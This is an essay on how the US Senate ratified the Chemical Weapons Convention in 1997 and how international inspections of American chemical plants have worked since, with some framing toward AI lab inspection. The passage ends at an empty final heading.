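# How the United States accepted international inspection of its chemical industry, and what that shows for AI

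## The treaty and the Senate fight of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into private factories to check compliance. Governments signed it in 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and must destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the inspectors. The United States joined after a long fight in the Senate, which writers on AI policy now cite when they ask whether the country would also admit inspectors to its AI laboratories and data centers.

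The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas in war but left governments free to make and store it. A ban on making it is harder to police, because many of the same chemicals have ordinary uses. Under the Convention's definition, set out in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming or medicine. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but can't show what a pesticide plant made last month, so companies must declare their relevant chemicals and activities each year to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW.

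How much a plant must declare depends on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds weapons agents and close precursors with little civilian use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers riskier chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 is for chemicals with large commercial markets, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Larger producers of "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a broad class of ordinary carbon compounds on none of the lists, must also make declarations.

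A routine inspection is a visit to a declared plant to check its declaration. A challenge inspection can be made at any site, declared or not, at short notice, when one member state suspects another of a violation. The Reagan administration had wanted such inspections "anytime, anywhere". Negotiators later softened this to managed access, under which the host may cover or withhold sensitive things but must show by other means that it complies.

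### From submission to the vote

President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate on 23 November 1993. Approval of a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Republicans had reason to support this one, since George Bush had presented a draft in Geneva as Reagan's vice president in 1984, and his own administration signed the finished text in January 1993. The military also had little to lose, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Senator Jeff Bingaman pointed out in the Congressional Record (1997) that, unlike other arms treaties of his time in the Senate, this one required the country to give up only capabilities it had already decided to give up. The remaining disputes were over the inspections, the money and the honesty of other members.

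After the Republicans won the Senate in 1994, Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms disliked the treaty, but he also held it up, along with other treaties and ambassadors' nominations, to make the Senate deal with his plan to fold several independent foreign-affairs agencies into the State Department. A deal in December 1995 let the committee take up the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee records that Helms introduced a resolution of ratification under that deal in April 1996, and that the committee promptly voted 12 to 6 to replace it with a text more favorable to the treaty, from Richard Lugar, a Republican, and five colleagues. The new text carried 7 conditions, which would bind the president, and 11 declarations of the Senate's views. The committee sent the treaty to the floor by 13 votes to 5.

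The full Senate was due to vote in September 1996, during a presidential campaign. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, who had been the Senate's majority leader until June, wrote to his successor, Trent Lott, questioning whether the ban was verifiable and truly global. Republican support fell, and the administration asked Lott to call off the vote rather than lose it.

A deadline revived the treaty. The Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, whether or not the United States had joined. Senator Paul Wellstone listed the consequences of joining late in the Congressional Record: no seat for at least a year on the executive council that would settle the detailed procedures, no American inspectors or officials at the OPCW, and trade restrictions on American chemical firms. On 17 April the Senate agreed unanimously to vote the following week.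 Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote*, credited the agreement to Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle. The agreement took the treaty out of Helms's committee without a new committee report. A day later the administration announced a plan to merge two of the independent agencies into the State Department, much as Helms had wanted.

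Opponents also got a vote on an alternative, a domestic bill to punish the acquisition and use of chemical weapons. The Senate passed it by 53 to 44 on the same day, 17 April (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 45*, 1997). Lugar replied that the bill dealt mainly with the aftermath of an attack on American soil and did nothing about other countries' stockpiles.

Dole changed his position on 23 April and endorsed ratification. The next evening the Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats voted in favor, so supporters needed 22 Republicans. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) lists 29 Republicans who voted yes, including Lott, and 26 who voted no.

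### The case against, and the replies

On the day the floor debate opened, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the treaty in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore, 1997). Moore called the vote a test of whether the Senate would safeguard the country's security. One opponent argued on the Senate floor that the treaty was neither global nor effectively verifiable, and that no technical means existed to find undeclared stocks (Congressional Record).

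Supporters conceded much of this. Lugar said in the Congressional Record that a determined country could probably hide a small program, and that intelligence officials had testified that small quantities were difficult to detect. His argument was about how much cheating would matter. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified that a single ton of agent might have a political effect, particularly in a terrorist attack, but Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war. Defense Department studies estimated that seriously disrupting American logistics would take several hundred to a thousand tons. Lugar added that the intelligence agencies would have to watch foreign chemical programs anyway, and that they regarded declarations and inspections as a net gain. These points are a decent reply to the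 charge that the treaty was useless, but they do not answer the charge that members could get away with small-scale cheating, and nobody in the debate really claimed that they did.

The argument about money was weaker. Senator Rod Grams said the treaty would cost taxpayers more than $100 million a year. Supporters responded with a cap on dues, which became one of the conditions, and compared the cost with what exporters would lose if the country stayed out. The cap covered only the regular annual dues, which were at most a quarter of Grams's figure, and allowed extra payments towards verifying the destruction of weapons. Estimates of what inspections would cost the plants were still guesses in 1997, since no inspections had taken place.

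Trade secrets worried senators more. One senator, who wanted to keep every proposed safeguard, warned in the Congressional Record that international teams would enter companies that had nothing to do with weapons and could take their secrets, perhaps to hostile governments. Lugar answered that agreements for each facility would fix in advance what inspectors could see on a routine inspection, and that managed access would limit what they could see on a challenge inspection. Firms could cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors entered an area and for how long. Employees would not have to answer questions unrelated to compliance. The government could also reject individual inspectors from the list the OPCW proposed each year.

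The same senator raised the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches and seizures. The treaty let officials into a business with no suspicion of wrongdoing, which opponents thought the amendment forbade. Supporters gave way on this point and wrote a warrant requirement into the resolution.

### Why the chemical companies wanted it

The chemical industry, which would be subject to the inspections, supported the treaty. Its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had worked with American negotiators for years, and the group's president testified before the committee in 1996. Fifty-three chief executives of large chemical companies then signed a letter warning that their companies stood to lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" if the Senate refused to approve the treaty. Lugar read the letter into the Congressional Record.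 Wellstone put the possible loss as high as $600 million.

The Convention itself restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 29 April 1997, firms in those countries would need end-user certificates (formal assurances about the buyer and the intended use) to export certain chemicals to members. After three years, members would stop trading some chemicals with non-members. Lugar noted in the Congressional Record that the United States had fought for these rules in the negotiations to press rogue states to join. The same rules now threatened American exporters. A large company with customers abroad was plainly better off accepting inspection and keeping access to those markets than avoiding inspection and losing that access. A firm that sold only at home had much less reason to accept inspection.

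Senator James Inhofe made a similar point. He said that the association spoke for 192 companies, "the giants", while thousands of smaller firms stood outside it, and that most of those firms opposed a treaty that would shut them out of the competition. The evidence on small business is mixed. The National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms, had voiced concern about the reporting rules in September 1996. By February 1997 one of its vice presidents was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that its members would not feel any effect, and the federation called reports of its opposition "100% incorrect". But its reasoning was that the reporting rules would probably not apply to its members, so its position is not evidence about the middle-sized chemical makers that the rules would cover, the firms Inhofe had most reason to invoke.

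### Thirty-three conditions, then twenty-eight

Between January and April 1997, Helms, Lott and Jon Kyl on one side, and Joseph Biden, Lugar and the administration on the other, negotiated a new resolution. They drafted 33 conditions and agreed on 28. The procedure for the other five gave each side something. On 23 April, as the Congressional Record shows, senators first rejected the full set of 33 by voice vote, which let Kyl and others go on record for a treaty with every safeguard attached. The Senate then reconsidered, adopted the 28 as a block, and left the five in the text, where senators could move to strike them but not to reword them. Supporters of the treaty needed a simple majority to strike each of the five, and then two-thirds to approve the resolution as it stood.

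People called all five "killer" conditions, although strictly only four were. Each of those four barred the president from ratifying until he had certified something that he could not certify by 29 April, and might never be able to.

Condition 29 barred the United States from joining the Convention until Russia had ratified it, complied with two earlier agreements on chemical weapons and ceased all chemical weapons activity. Lugar replied that this gave the decision to hardliners in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, and that American ratification was the best way to persuade them. But RFE/RL (1997) reported that the Duma postponed its own ratification the day after the Senate vote, citing economic conditions. Russia did ratify that November, which is consistent with Lugar's prediction but does not prove it.

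Under condition 30, the United States could not have joined the treaty until every country with an offensive chemical program, including China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Iraq, and every other state sponsor of terrorism had joined. Grams argued that a ban that left out the most likely attackers would not protect American soldiers. Supporters of the treaty answered that the condition would let those governments decide when America could join. North Korea has still not joined, so the condition would have kept the United States out to this day. The Senate voted 71 to 29 to remove it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 46*.

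Condition 31, the one that would not have blocked ratification, required the government to refuse all inspectors from countries that had supported terrorism or broken American nonproliferation law. Lugar thought other members would bar American inspectors in return, and getting Americans onto inspection teams was one of the reasons for joining. Supporters had prepared a milder version that required the president to tell the intelligence committees the nationality of every approved inspector and anything known against them, but the critics would not consider it.

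No president could have met conditions 32 and 33. Condition 32 required the other members to delete article X, on help for countries under chemical attack, and amend article XI, on trade and scientific exchange. Opponents feared that the two articles would oblige America to share technology with Iran or Cuba, but any single member could veto such an amendment. Clinton instead addressed this fear in a letter to Lott, saying that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if members abused those articles. Condition 33 required high confidence that American intelligence could detect the illicit production or storage of one metric ton of agent within a year, which the agencies had already said they could not provide.

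The Senate removed all five conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* says that supporters and opponents of the treaty agreed to eliminate them, but 29 senators voted to keep condition 30, which suggests that a large share of Republicans had agreed only to let the Senate decide whether to keep them.

The 28 that survived run almost as long as the treaty. The full text, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997), sorts roughly like this:

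| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Protecting American firms and citizens | 9, 16, 18, 21, 23, 28 |
| Watching other members' compliance and guarding US intelligence | 5, 10, 13 |
| Controlling the OPCW's money and management | 2, 3, 4, 22 |
| Export controls and aid to other members | 7, 14, 15 |
| Military policy, terrorism and destruction of old stocks | 8, 11, 19, 26, 27 |
| Defending the Constitution and the Senate's treaty powers | 1, 6, 12, 17, 20, 24, 25 |

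Seven of them matter most for inspected firms or for later treaties:

- Condition 5 bars the government from giving intelligence to the OPCW until procedures exist to protect sources and methods, including the removal of anything that could betray them.
- Condition 10 requires the executive branch to offer Congress at least four briefings a year on compliance and to file an annual country-by-country report, because of the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor the ban.
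- Condition 16 withholds half of the annual American dues if an OPCW employee willfully leaks confidential business information, a US firm or person loses money by it, and the OPCW neither lifts the employee's legal immunity nor otherwise settles the matter.
- Condition 18 keeps every sample that inspectors collect in the United States out of foreign laboratories.
- Condition 22 caps the regular annual dues at $25 million, with an adjustment for inflation every three years from 2000.
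- Condition 25 declares that the Senate will consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties, which need two-thirds of its votes, and so discourages presidents from seeking simple majorities in both houses instead.
- Condition 28 requires a warrant whenever a site's owner refuses consent: an administrative one for a routine inspection and a criminal one, with probable cause, for a challenge inspection.

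Hardly any of the protection for firms was in the 1996 resolution. That text had no warrant rule, no limit on samples, no penalty for leaks and no cap on dues; the nearest thing was a declaration that the government should turn away inspectors likely to pry. So the terms on which American plants opened their doors date almost entirely from the last months of bargaining, and it was opponents and waverers who extracted them. Chuck Hagel, a first-year Republican from Nebraska, described the effect on his own vote in the Congressional Record: "I would have voted against this treaty in its original form." He singled out the warrants, the sample rule, the cap and the protection of intelligence. (He also overstated the first of these, telling the Senate that inspectors would need a warrant to enter any American facility, when the text asks for one only if the owner refuses.)

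It is harder to say how many other Republicans the conditions won over. Half of the Republicans on Helms's committee had voted in 1996 to send the treaty to the floor without the conditions, and by April 1997 the deadline, Dole's endorsement and Clinton's letter also gave Republicans reasons to vote for it.

In his message to the Senate, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement all 28 conditions, but "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities". On 25 April he sent Congress the certifications the conditions required and ratified the treaty, four days before it took effect.

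## Routine inspections of US chemical plants since 2000

The first international inspection of a private American chemical plant took place in May 2000, three years after the Convention took effect. The OPCW's inspectors had nothing to check until companies sent in declarations. Ratification had bound the government, but companies had no duty to declare anything until Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which became law on 21 October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its rules on 30 December 1999. Commerce gives these dates in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a 2025 filing that justifies the program's paperwork requirements for companies.

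### From declaration to warrant

A plant can expect inspectors if its annual production passes a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the program for the Commerce Department, sets out the thresholds in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the rules in force in April 2026. The thresholds are 100 grams for Schedule 1 chemicals, 10 metric tons for most Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 metric tons for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. No American company currently declares a Schedule 1 plant. About three-quarters of the declarations and reports that Commerce counted in its 2025 filing concerned unscheduled chemicals, such as the acetone in nail-polish remover.

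The OPCW chooses the sites. For Schedule 2 plants it weighs the danger of the chemical, the character of the site and the results of earlier visits. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants a computer makes a random draw, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. The OPCW may visit any of these sites at most twice in a calendar year, and it may make no more than 20 visits a year to American Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined. (The 1998 Act looks stricter, because a warrant application must show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. But that counts only visits already made, so it leaves room for a second.)

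The OPCW notifies the State Department at least 48 hours before its team reaches a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours before it reaches a Schedule 3 or unscheduled one. The State Department must send the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. BIS sends its own notice, asks whether the owner consents, and may offer a free advance team to help the plant prepare. If the owner has not agreed within four hours, BIS applies for a warrant.

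Under the 1998 Act an owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The U.S. Congress also closed an obvious back door: the government may not make anyone waive constitutional rights for the Convention's sake in return for a federal contract or benefit. Still, a refusal would probably gain an owner little, because an administrative warrant is easy to get if the OPCW has followed its own procedures. The government submits an affidavit to a federal judge, normally without the owner taking part. It must show that:

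- the Convention is in force for the United States;
- the plant has to make declarations and is open to routine inspection;
- the inspectors are coming to check the things the Convention lets them check at that type of plant;
- the OPCW selected the site by the proper procedure;
- the visit stays within the yearly limits and the limits on length.

The affidavit must also list the areas and documents the inspectors want to see, and the inspection's earliest start and latest finish. It does not address whether the owner has done anything wrong. If it covers every required point, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. Opponents complained in 1997 that inspectors would enter businesses without suspicion, and inspectors still can. But a judge must first check that the plant was chosen by a fixed procedure rather than on an official's whim.

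The Act also makes it an offense to willfully refuse entry to an authorized inspection or to disrupt one. The penalty is up to $25,000 a day, and a knowing violation can bring a year in prison. Because owners have the right to withhold consent, this seems to mean that they may refuse the government's request without penalty but may not defy the warrant that follows.

### Inside the plant

A host team led by Commerce accompanies the inspectors at all times, and the Act requires an FBI agent on every visit. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), testimony for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the agent's job as counterintelligence. The Act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from coming along. The reason is not in the Act, but it is probably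 that companies feared a weapons inspection would lead to a fine for pollution or an unsafe workplace.

That would also fit the list of records that the U.S. Congress placed off limits to inspectors, which includes data kept to comply with environmental and workplace-safety rules. The list also covers financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, as well as sales and marketing data other than shipment data. Inspectors may still see these records if the Convention requires it.

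By September 2000, according to Brock, the government had kept Cuban and Iranian nationals out of American facilities by using its right to reject inspectors. The executive branch thus chose to do part of what condition 31 would have required.

When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff brief them for up to three hours on safety, the site's layout and the declared activities. The inspection itself can then last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unscheduled plant, unless the host team agrees to more. It normally starts with a drive around the site, which officials call a "windshield tour".

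One aim of the tour is to show that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* gives companies a list of features that might suggest otherwise, such as armed guards, guard dogs, decontamination equipment, blast protection and emergency shelters. BIS notes that American plants often have these for ordinary reasons, so staff should be ready to explain them. Such features are circumstantial evidence at best, and a plant without them may still be making Schedule 1 chemicals.

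The inspectors then walk through the declared plant, following the process from raw material storage through the reaction vessels to the waste. They may photograph equipment, interview staff and take samples, although the owner decides who draws the sample. The laboratory tests only for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the two sides agree otherwise. If the plant's representatives dispute a request for access, the leader of the host team decides whether it is reasonable.

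Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the inspectors go over their written preliminary findings with the host team and the plant's staff. According to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, they do not give a pass or fail grade. The OPCW issues a final report about two weeks after the inspectors return home, and the company can comment on it through BIS. Finally, the company must tell BIS within 90 days what the inspection cost.

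### Checking the books

The most searching part of a Schedule 2 inspection takes place in an office. The inspectors ask for a material balance for the current year and the three before it. For a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, BIS suggests this equation:

opening stock + amount produced = transfers + closing stock

Everything the plant had or made during the year must either have left the site or still be there. The invented figures below are for a plant that makes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas.

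| Metric tons (invented) | Books balance | Shortfall | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Produced | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| **To account for** | **350** | **350** | **350** |
| Transfers | 325 | 325 | 335 |
| Closing stock | 25 | 19 | 25 |
| **Accounted for** | **350** | **344** | **360** |
| Gap | 0 | 6 missing | 10 too many |

In the second case, six tons are missing, and the plant has to explain why. BIS lists several common causes, including throwing material away as waste, reblending a bad batch, leaving residue in drums and tank wagons, and making arithmetical mistakes. If waste records account for four tons and drum residue for one and a half, half a ton remains unexplained. If nothing accounts for the six tons, the inspectors have to consider whether someone diverted them. The surplus in the third case suggests production or purchases that the plant did not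 record.

The check relies on the company's own numbers, which would still balance if the company falsified production and transfers by the same amount. Inspectors therefore ask for individual batch records, and they can compare one year's closing stock with the next year's opening stock. The check also works less well at large plants. At a hypothetical plant making 5,000 tons a year, a one percent measurement error is 50 tons, far more than the missing six tons.

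Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants do not have to provide a material balance. Inspectors instead spot-check production logs, maintenance records or utility reports to see whether output falls within the range the plant declared.

### A quarrel over access

Steve Goldman, the Commerce official whose office hosted the inspections, thought the OPCW's inspection methods were incomplete. In a September 2002 speech, he praised the material balance as a sound way to detect the diversion of Schedule 2 chemicals. But every industry inspection also had to verify the absence of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and the OPCW had no method for that.

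A chemical complex often contains several plants, and the owner may have to declare only some of them. In 2000 and 2001 inspectors asked to enter buildings outside the declared plants. The host teams refused, because the Convention allowed such access only to clear up an ambiguity. According to Goldman, the inspectors would not name an ambiguity and wanted to choose buildings at random. As a result, several American plants had "uncertainties" on their inspection records. The OPCW acknowledged that these reflected a disagreement about the access rules, not a suspicion of a violation. Later inspectors began to state an ambiguity when they asked for access, and the United States let them in. The two sides resolved all the uncertainties.

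Goldman was a party to the dispute, but GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004) supports his account of the outcome. Its auditors found that the two sides had settled which parts of declared sites were open to inspection, and US officials and industry representatives described the work as cooperative. The settlement favored the American reading, but it had a drawback, since a plant with something to hide could prepare more easily for a request that came with reasons than for a random choice of building. Goldman doubted that inspectors without a proper method could do an effective job at a large complex in 24 hours when the host had to agree to most of the access, though he insisted on keeping those restrictions.

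### Protecting trade secrets

BIS warns companies that the host team will not treat information as confidential unless the plant has identified it as such. Its suggestions for protecting secrets include blacking out irrelevant parts of records, logging off computers and planning routes around sensitive areas.

The first companies to host inspectors took steps to protect their secrets. Brock told a House subcommittee in September 2000 that one company had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom the inspectors would not enter. Another covered the parts of its pipes that showed which chemicals ran through them, and a third covered its procedures manuals. One plant made sure every screen in its control room showed something harmless before the inspectors came in. Some companies wrote summary sheets because their raw production data would have revealed too much. The officials GAO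 interviewed believed they had protected their secrets and still satisfied the inspectors.

A company may not know that it has lost a secret until a competitor's product appears years later. Congress prepared for this with an unusually generous liability rule. A company that believes it lost a secret through an inspection can sue the United States, even if a foreign inspector was responsible, and the government gives up its usual immunity. The company must first notify the State Department, which then has a year to seek redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must make an initial case that someone disclosed or took its information without authorization because of what the OPCW's staff did or failed to do. If it succeeds, the government has to disprove the claim.

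In effect, taxpayers insure the plant against leaks. The government can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country, and the Act requires sanctions of at least ten years against an inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and against foreign firms that knowingly helped with a leak. Separate provisions exempt business secrets from freedom-of-information requests and make officials who leak them, including OPCW employees, liable to up to five years in prison. These measures go well beyond the penalty for leaks in condition 16. But a firm might find it very hard to prove its initial case, because it would have to trace a rival's knowledge back to a two-day visit.

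Brock, Goldman, GAO's 2004 report and Commerce's 2025 filing record no case of an American firm refusing consent or claiming that it lost a trade secret. The Act requires the president to list any such claims in a yearly report to Congress. The report has a classified and an unclassified version.

The industry had also worried about bad publicity. One industry official told GAO that the worst outcome would be a small technical error followed by a headline saying the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection. Brock found no bad publicity at the first seven companies. Some had kept quiet about the inspections, including one whose neighbors already objected to the plant, while others had told the community in advance.

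### What an inspection costs

Those seven companies reported costs ranging from $6,000 to $107,000. GAO did not audit the figures, and Commerce had not told companies which costs to count. One company included a practice inspection, and another included the cost of briefing its executives afterwards. One shut down production for safety reasons and included the lost business in its costs. Two hired outside lawyers. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. By 1 September 2000 inspectors had visited only nine American industrial sites, all of which handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals and so faced the most demanding inspections. Brock expected inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants to cost less.

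The limited later figures support that. In the 2025 filing, Commerce counted 21 inspections, without giving the year, and put the average cost reported by companies at $11,928. That is near the bottom of the range from 2000, even before adjusting for inflation, though the average now includes short visits as well as long ones. The government spent more, an average of $24,731 per inspection, which covered the host team's pay, travel and equipment and the FBI's share.

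The same filing also contains a much higher estimate of the companies' burden, which assumes 577 hours of work per inspection. At the $56.52 an hour that Commerce uses elsewhere in the document, labor alone would cost about $32,600, nearly three times the reported average of $11,928. Most of the difference arises because the hours, according to a footnote, come from mock inspections held at one Schedule 1 and one Schedule 2 facility before the rules took effect, although the main text also attributes them to reports from industry. The reported average is probably the better guide because it comes from real inspections, though companies may differ in what they count.

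Twenty-one inspections cost companies a total of about $250,000 using the lower figure and $685,000 using the higher one. Either sum is tiny compared with the export sales that the chief executives had feared losing, so the choice between the two figures hardly matters for the industry as a whole.

American plants have rarely used the facility agreements that Lugar had presented to senators as a protection. According to the Commerce Department, plants have requested and received only two. The Act makes these agreements the default for Schedule 2 plants, but it lets the owner and the OPCW agree that one isn't needed, and since 2011 the OPCW's members have left that decision to be made case by case. Most companies have relied instead on the general rules and the host team.

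### How often inspectors come

Most American chemical plants are rarely inspected. Commerce received roughly 490 declarations for unscheduled chemicals in one year. If each came from a different plant, and those plants received all 20 annual visits allowed under the cap, each could expect an inspection about once every 25 years. Some of those plants are too small to qualify for inspection, which shortens the interval for the others, but Schedule 3 plants share the same 20 visits, which lengthens it.

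Coverage elsewhere has been thin too. GAO found that by the end of 2003 the OPCW had inspected 163 of the 4,492 unscheduled plants that members had declared. These plants mostly make harmless products, but some could switch to making weapons agents. The OPCW estimated that fewer than a fifth posed a highly relevant risk. It has since shifted its inspections towards unscheduled plants, which received 32 of the 85 industry inspections in 2002. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records that they received 130 of the 200 inspections in 2025, which covered 39 countries in total.

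The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its director-general warned in March 2026 that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from meeting the 2026 target. Even if the OPCW meets both targets, inspections of American plants may not increase much, because the United States, with 21 inspections in the year Commerce counted, was probably already close to its cap on visits to Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants.

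## Challenge inspections and the US power to refuse them

Routine inspections cover only the plants that companies have declared, and a government secretly making nerve agent would be unlikely to declare the factory. Negotiators therefore added the challenge inspection, which can cover any site, even a private house. No member had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so the procedure has been used only in training exercises. American law adds several ways to stop an inspection that the Convention would allow.

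### From request to report

A state sends its request for a challenge inspection to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request must include the site, the rule that the accuser thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind the suspicion (Hersey and Ventura, *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, 1998). The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of its members, or 31 votes, to find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

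The later deadlines run from the moment the inspectors land, which in the United States means at Washington Dulles Airport. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a bulletin for companies from May 2004, gives these limits for an undeclared site:

| Hours after landing | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW has notified the United States |
| 12 | US officials are recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
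| 36 | The inspectors have reached the site and can take over the watch |
| 108 | The inspectors have access inside the perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection is over, if it used all of its 84 hours |

The watch on the exits is meant to stop anyone from removing evidence while the two sides argue about access. US officials log, photograph or film traffic leaving by land, air or water. The inspectors may look inside departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but they may not search people or their private cars. Someone could still remove evidence before the watch starts, which can be a full day after the OPCW's notice.

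Most of the wait before entry is for settling the perimeter. The accusing state draws a perimeter around the area it wants inspected, and the host may propose another. The host's version must enclose the whole requested area, so it can't exclude a suspicious building, and it should normally run close to the site's fence. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version becomes final. In the meantime, the inspectors may work in a 50-meter strip outside the perimeter, where they can watch the exits and may be able to sample air, soil or waste water.

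After the briefing, the inspectors have at most 84 hours inside, unless the host agrees to more. The accusing state may send an observer if the host accepts one. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors but is not bound by the Convention's confidentiality rules, so a company has good reason to want the observer's access limited. The director-general sends the final report to the Executive Council within 30 days, and the council considers whether the accused state broke the Convention.

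### What the host may hide

Inside an undeclared site, the inspectors and the host team negotiate access to each area. The host may use the measures Lugar had described to senators, such as covering equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the host may also limit sample testing to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products.

The host may also offer random selection, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and inspectors may pick five. If one building contains nerve agent, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 60 percent. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large program than a single hidden laboratory. American host teams had resisted random selection during routine inspections, where it would have let inspectors into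 more buildings, but in a challenge inspection it can keep them out of most of the site.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. If it covers a reactor, for example, it might let the inspectors test a swab from the outlet pipe for scheduled chemicals. Hersey and Ventura doubted that such substitutes could work, because a host that denied full access would have little to offer except its word. Their objection is fair when the host closes a whole site but weaker when it covers a single machine.

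### The American limits

If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the 1998 Act requires the government to get a criminal warrant, as condition 28 had required. The government must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act, and the warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The judge receives the accusing state's evidence or reasons, along with anything the US government can add.

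Section 307 of the Act separately allows the president to deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The wording covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. The section sets no standard of proof and does not require the president to give reasons. Its only restraint is an opening phrase that refusals should be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. The president's yearly report to Congress must describe inspections that other countries disrupted or delayed, but its required contents do not include inspections refused in the United States. Both section 307 and the criminal warrant rule were still in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code in November 2025.

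The Act also repeats condition 18's ban on sending American samples to foreign laboratories. The OPCW can analyze samples with a mobile laboratory that its inspectors bring or through a network of approved laboratories in member states. Any American sample that needs more than the mobile equipment therefore has to go to a laboratory in the United States. A country that suspects the US government of cheating may not find the result very convincing.

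### When the judge asks for evidence

Suppose a foreign government names an undeclared pesticide plant in Ohio. The OPCW notifies Washington at noon on Monday, and the inspectors land at midnight. US officials must be watching the exits by noon on Tuesday, and the inspectors must reach the plant by noon on Wednesday. They are due inside by noon on Saturday.

The owner refuses on Monday evening, so the Justice Department asks a judge for a criminal warrant. The department has satellite photographs of new ventilation stacks and a statement from the accusing government that a source has reported nerve agent production. The judge wants to know who the source is, how the source knows and which building to search.

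Those questions come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). A judge must decide whether, given all the circumstances, there is a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. An informant's reliability and means of knowing count heavily. But the accusing government may refuse to answer questions about its source, because doing so could expose a spy, and the Convention does not oblige it to reveal its sources. Hersey and Ventura concluded that a foreign request would probably fail this test. They were analyzing an April 1997 bill that would have allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections. They wrote that its drafters knew a criminal warrant would probably be impracticable, but Congress later required one.

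If the judge says no, nobody may lawfully force entry to the plant, and by Saturday noon the Convention's deadline for access will have passed. The government could offer soil samples from outside the fence, traffic logs and its own files on the plant, but the accuser would probably assume that the Americans were hiding something.

Hersey and Ventura also worried that the time needed to get a warrant would put the United States in breach. Time seems a smaller problem than lack of evidence, because in this example the government has five days and the owner would not normally take part in the hearing. American agencies might supply the missing evidence from their own intelligence, but if they had enough for a warrant, the FBI could search the plant without the OPCW. An innocent owner might consent to an inspection to end the suspicion. The warrant rule would therefore matter most when an owner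 had something to hide and the evidence was still thin, which is roughly the situation that challenge inspections were meant for.

At government sites, section 307 is a more important obstacle than the warrant requirement, because the government can consent to an inspection without a warrant, but the president can use section 307 to refuse it. A foreign state that suspected a secret American weapons program might well ask to inspect a military laboratory rather than a private factory.

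### Could Congress have chosen an easier warrant?

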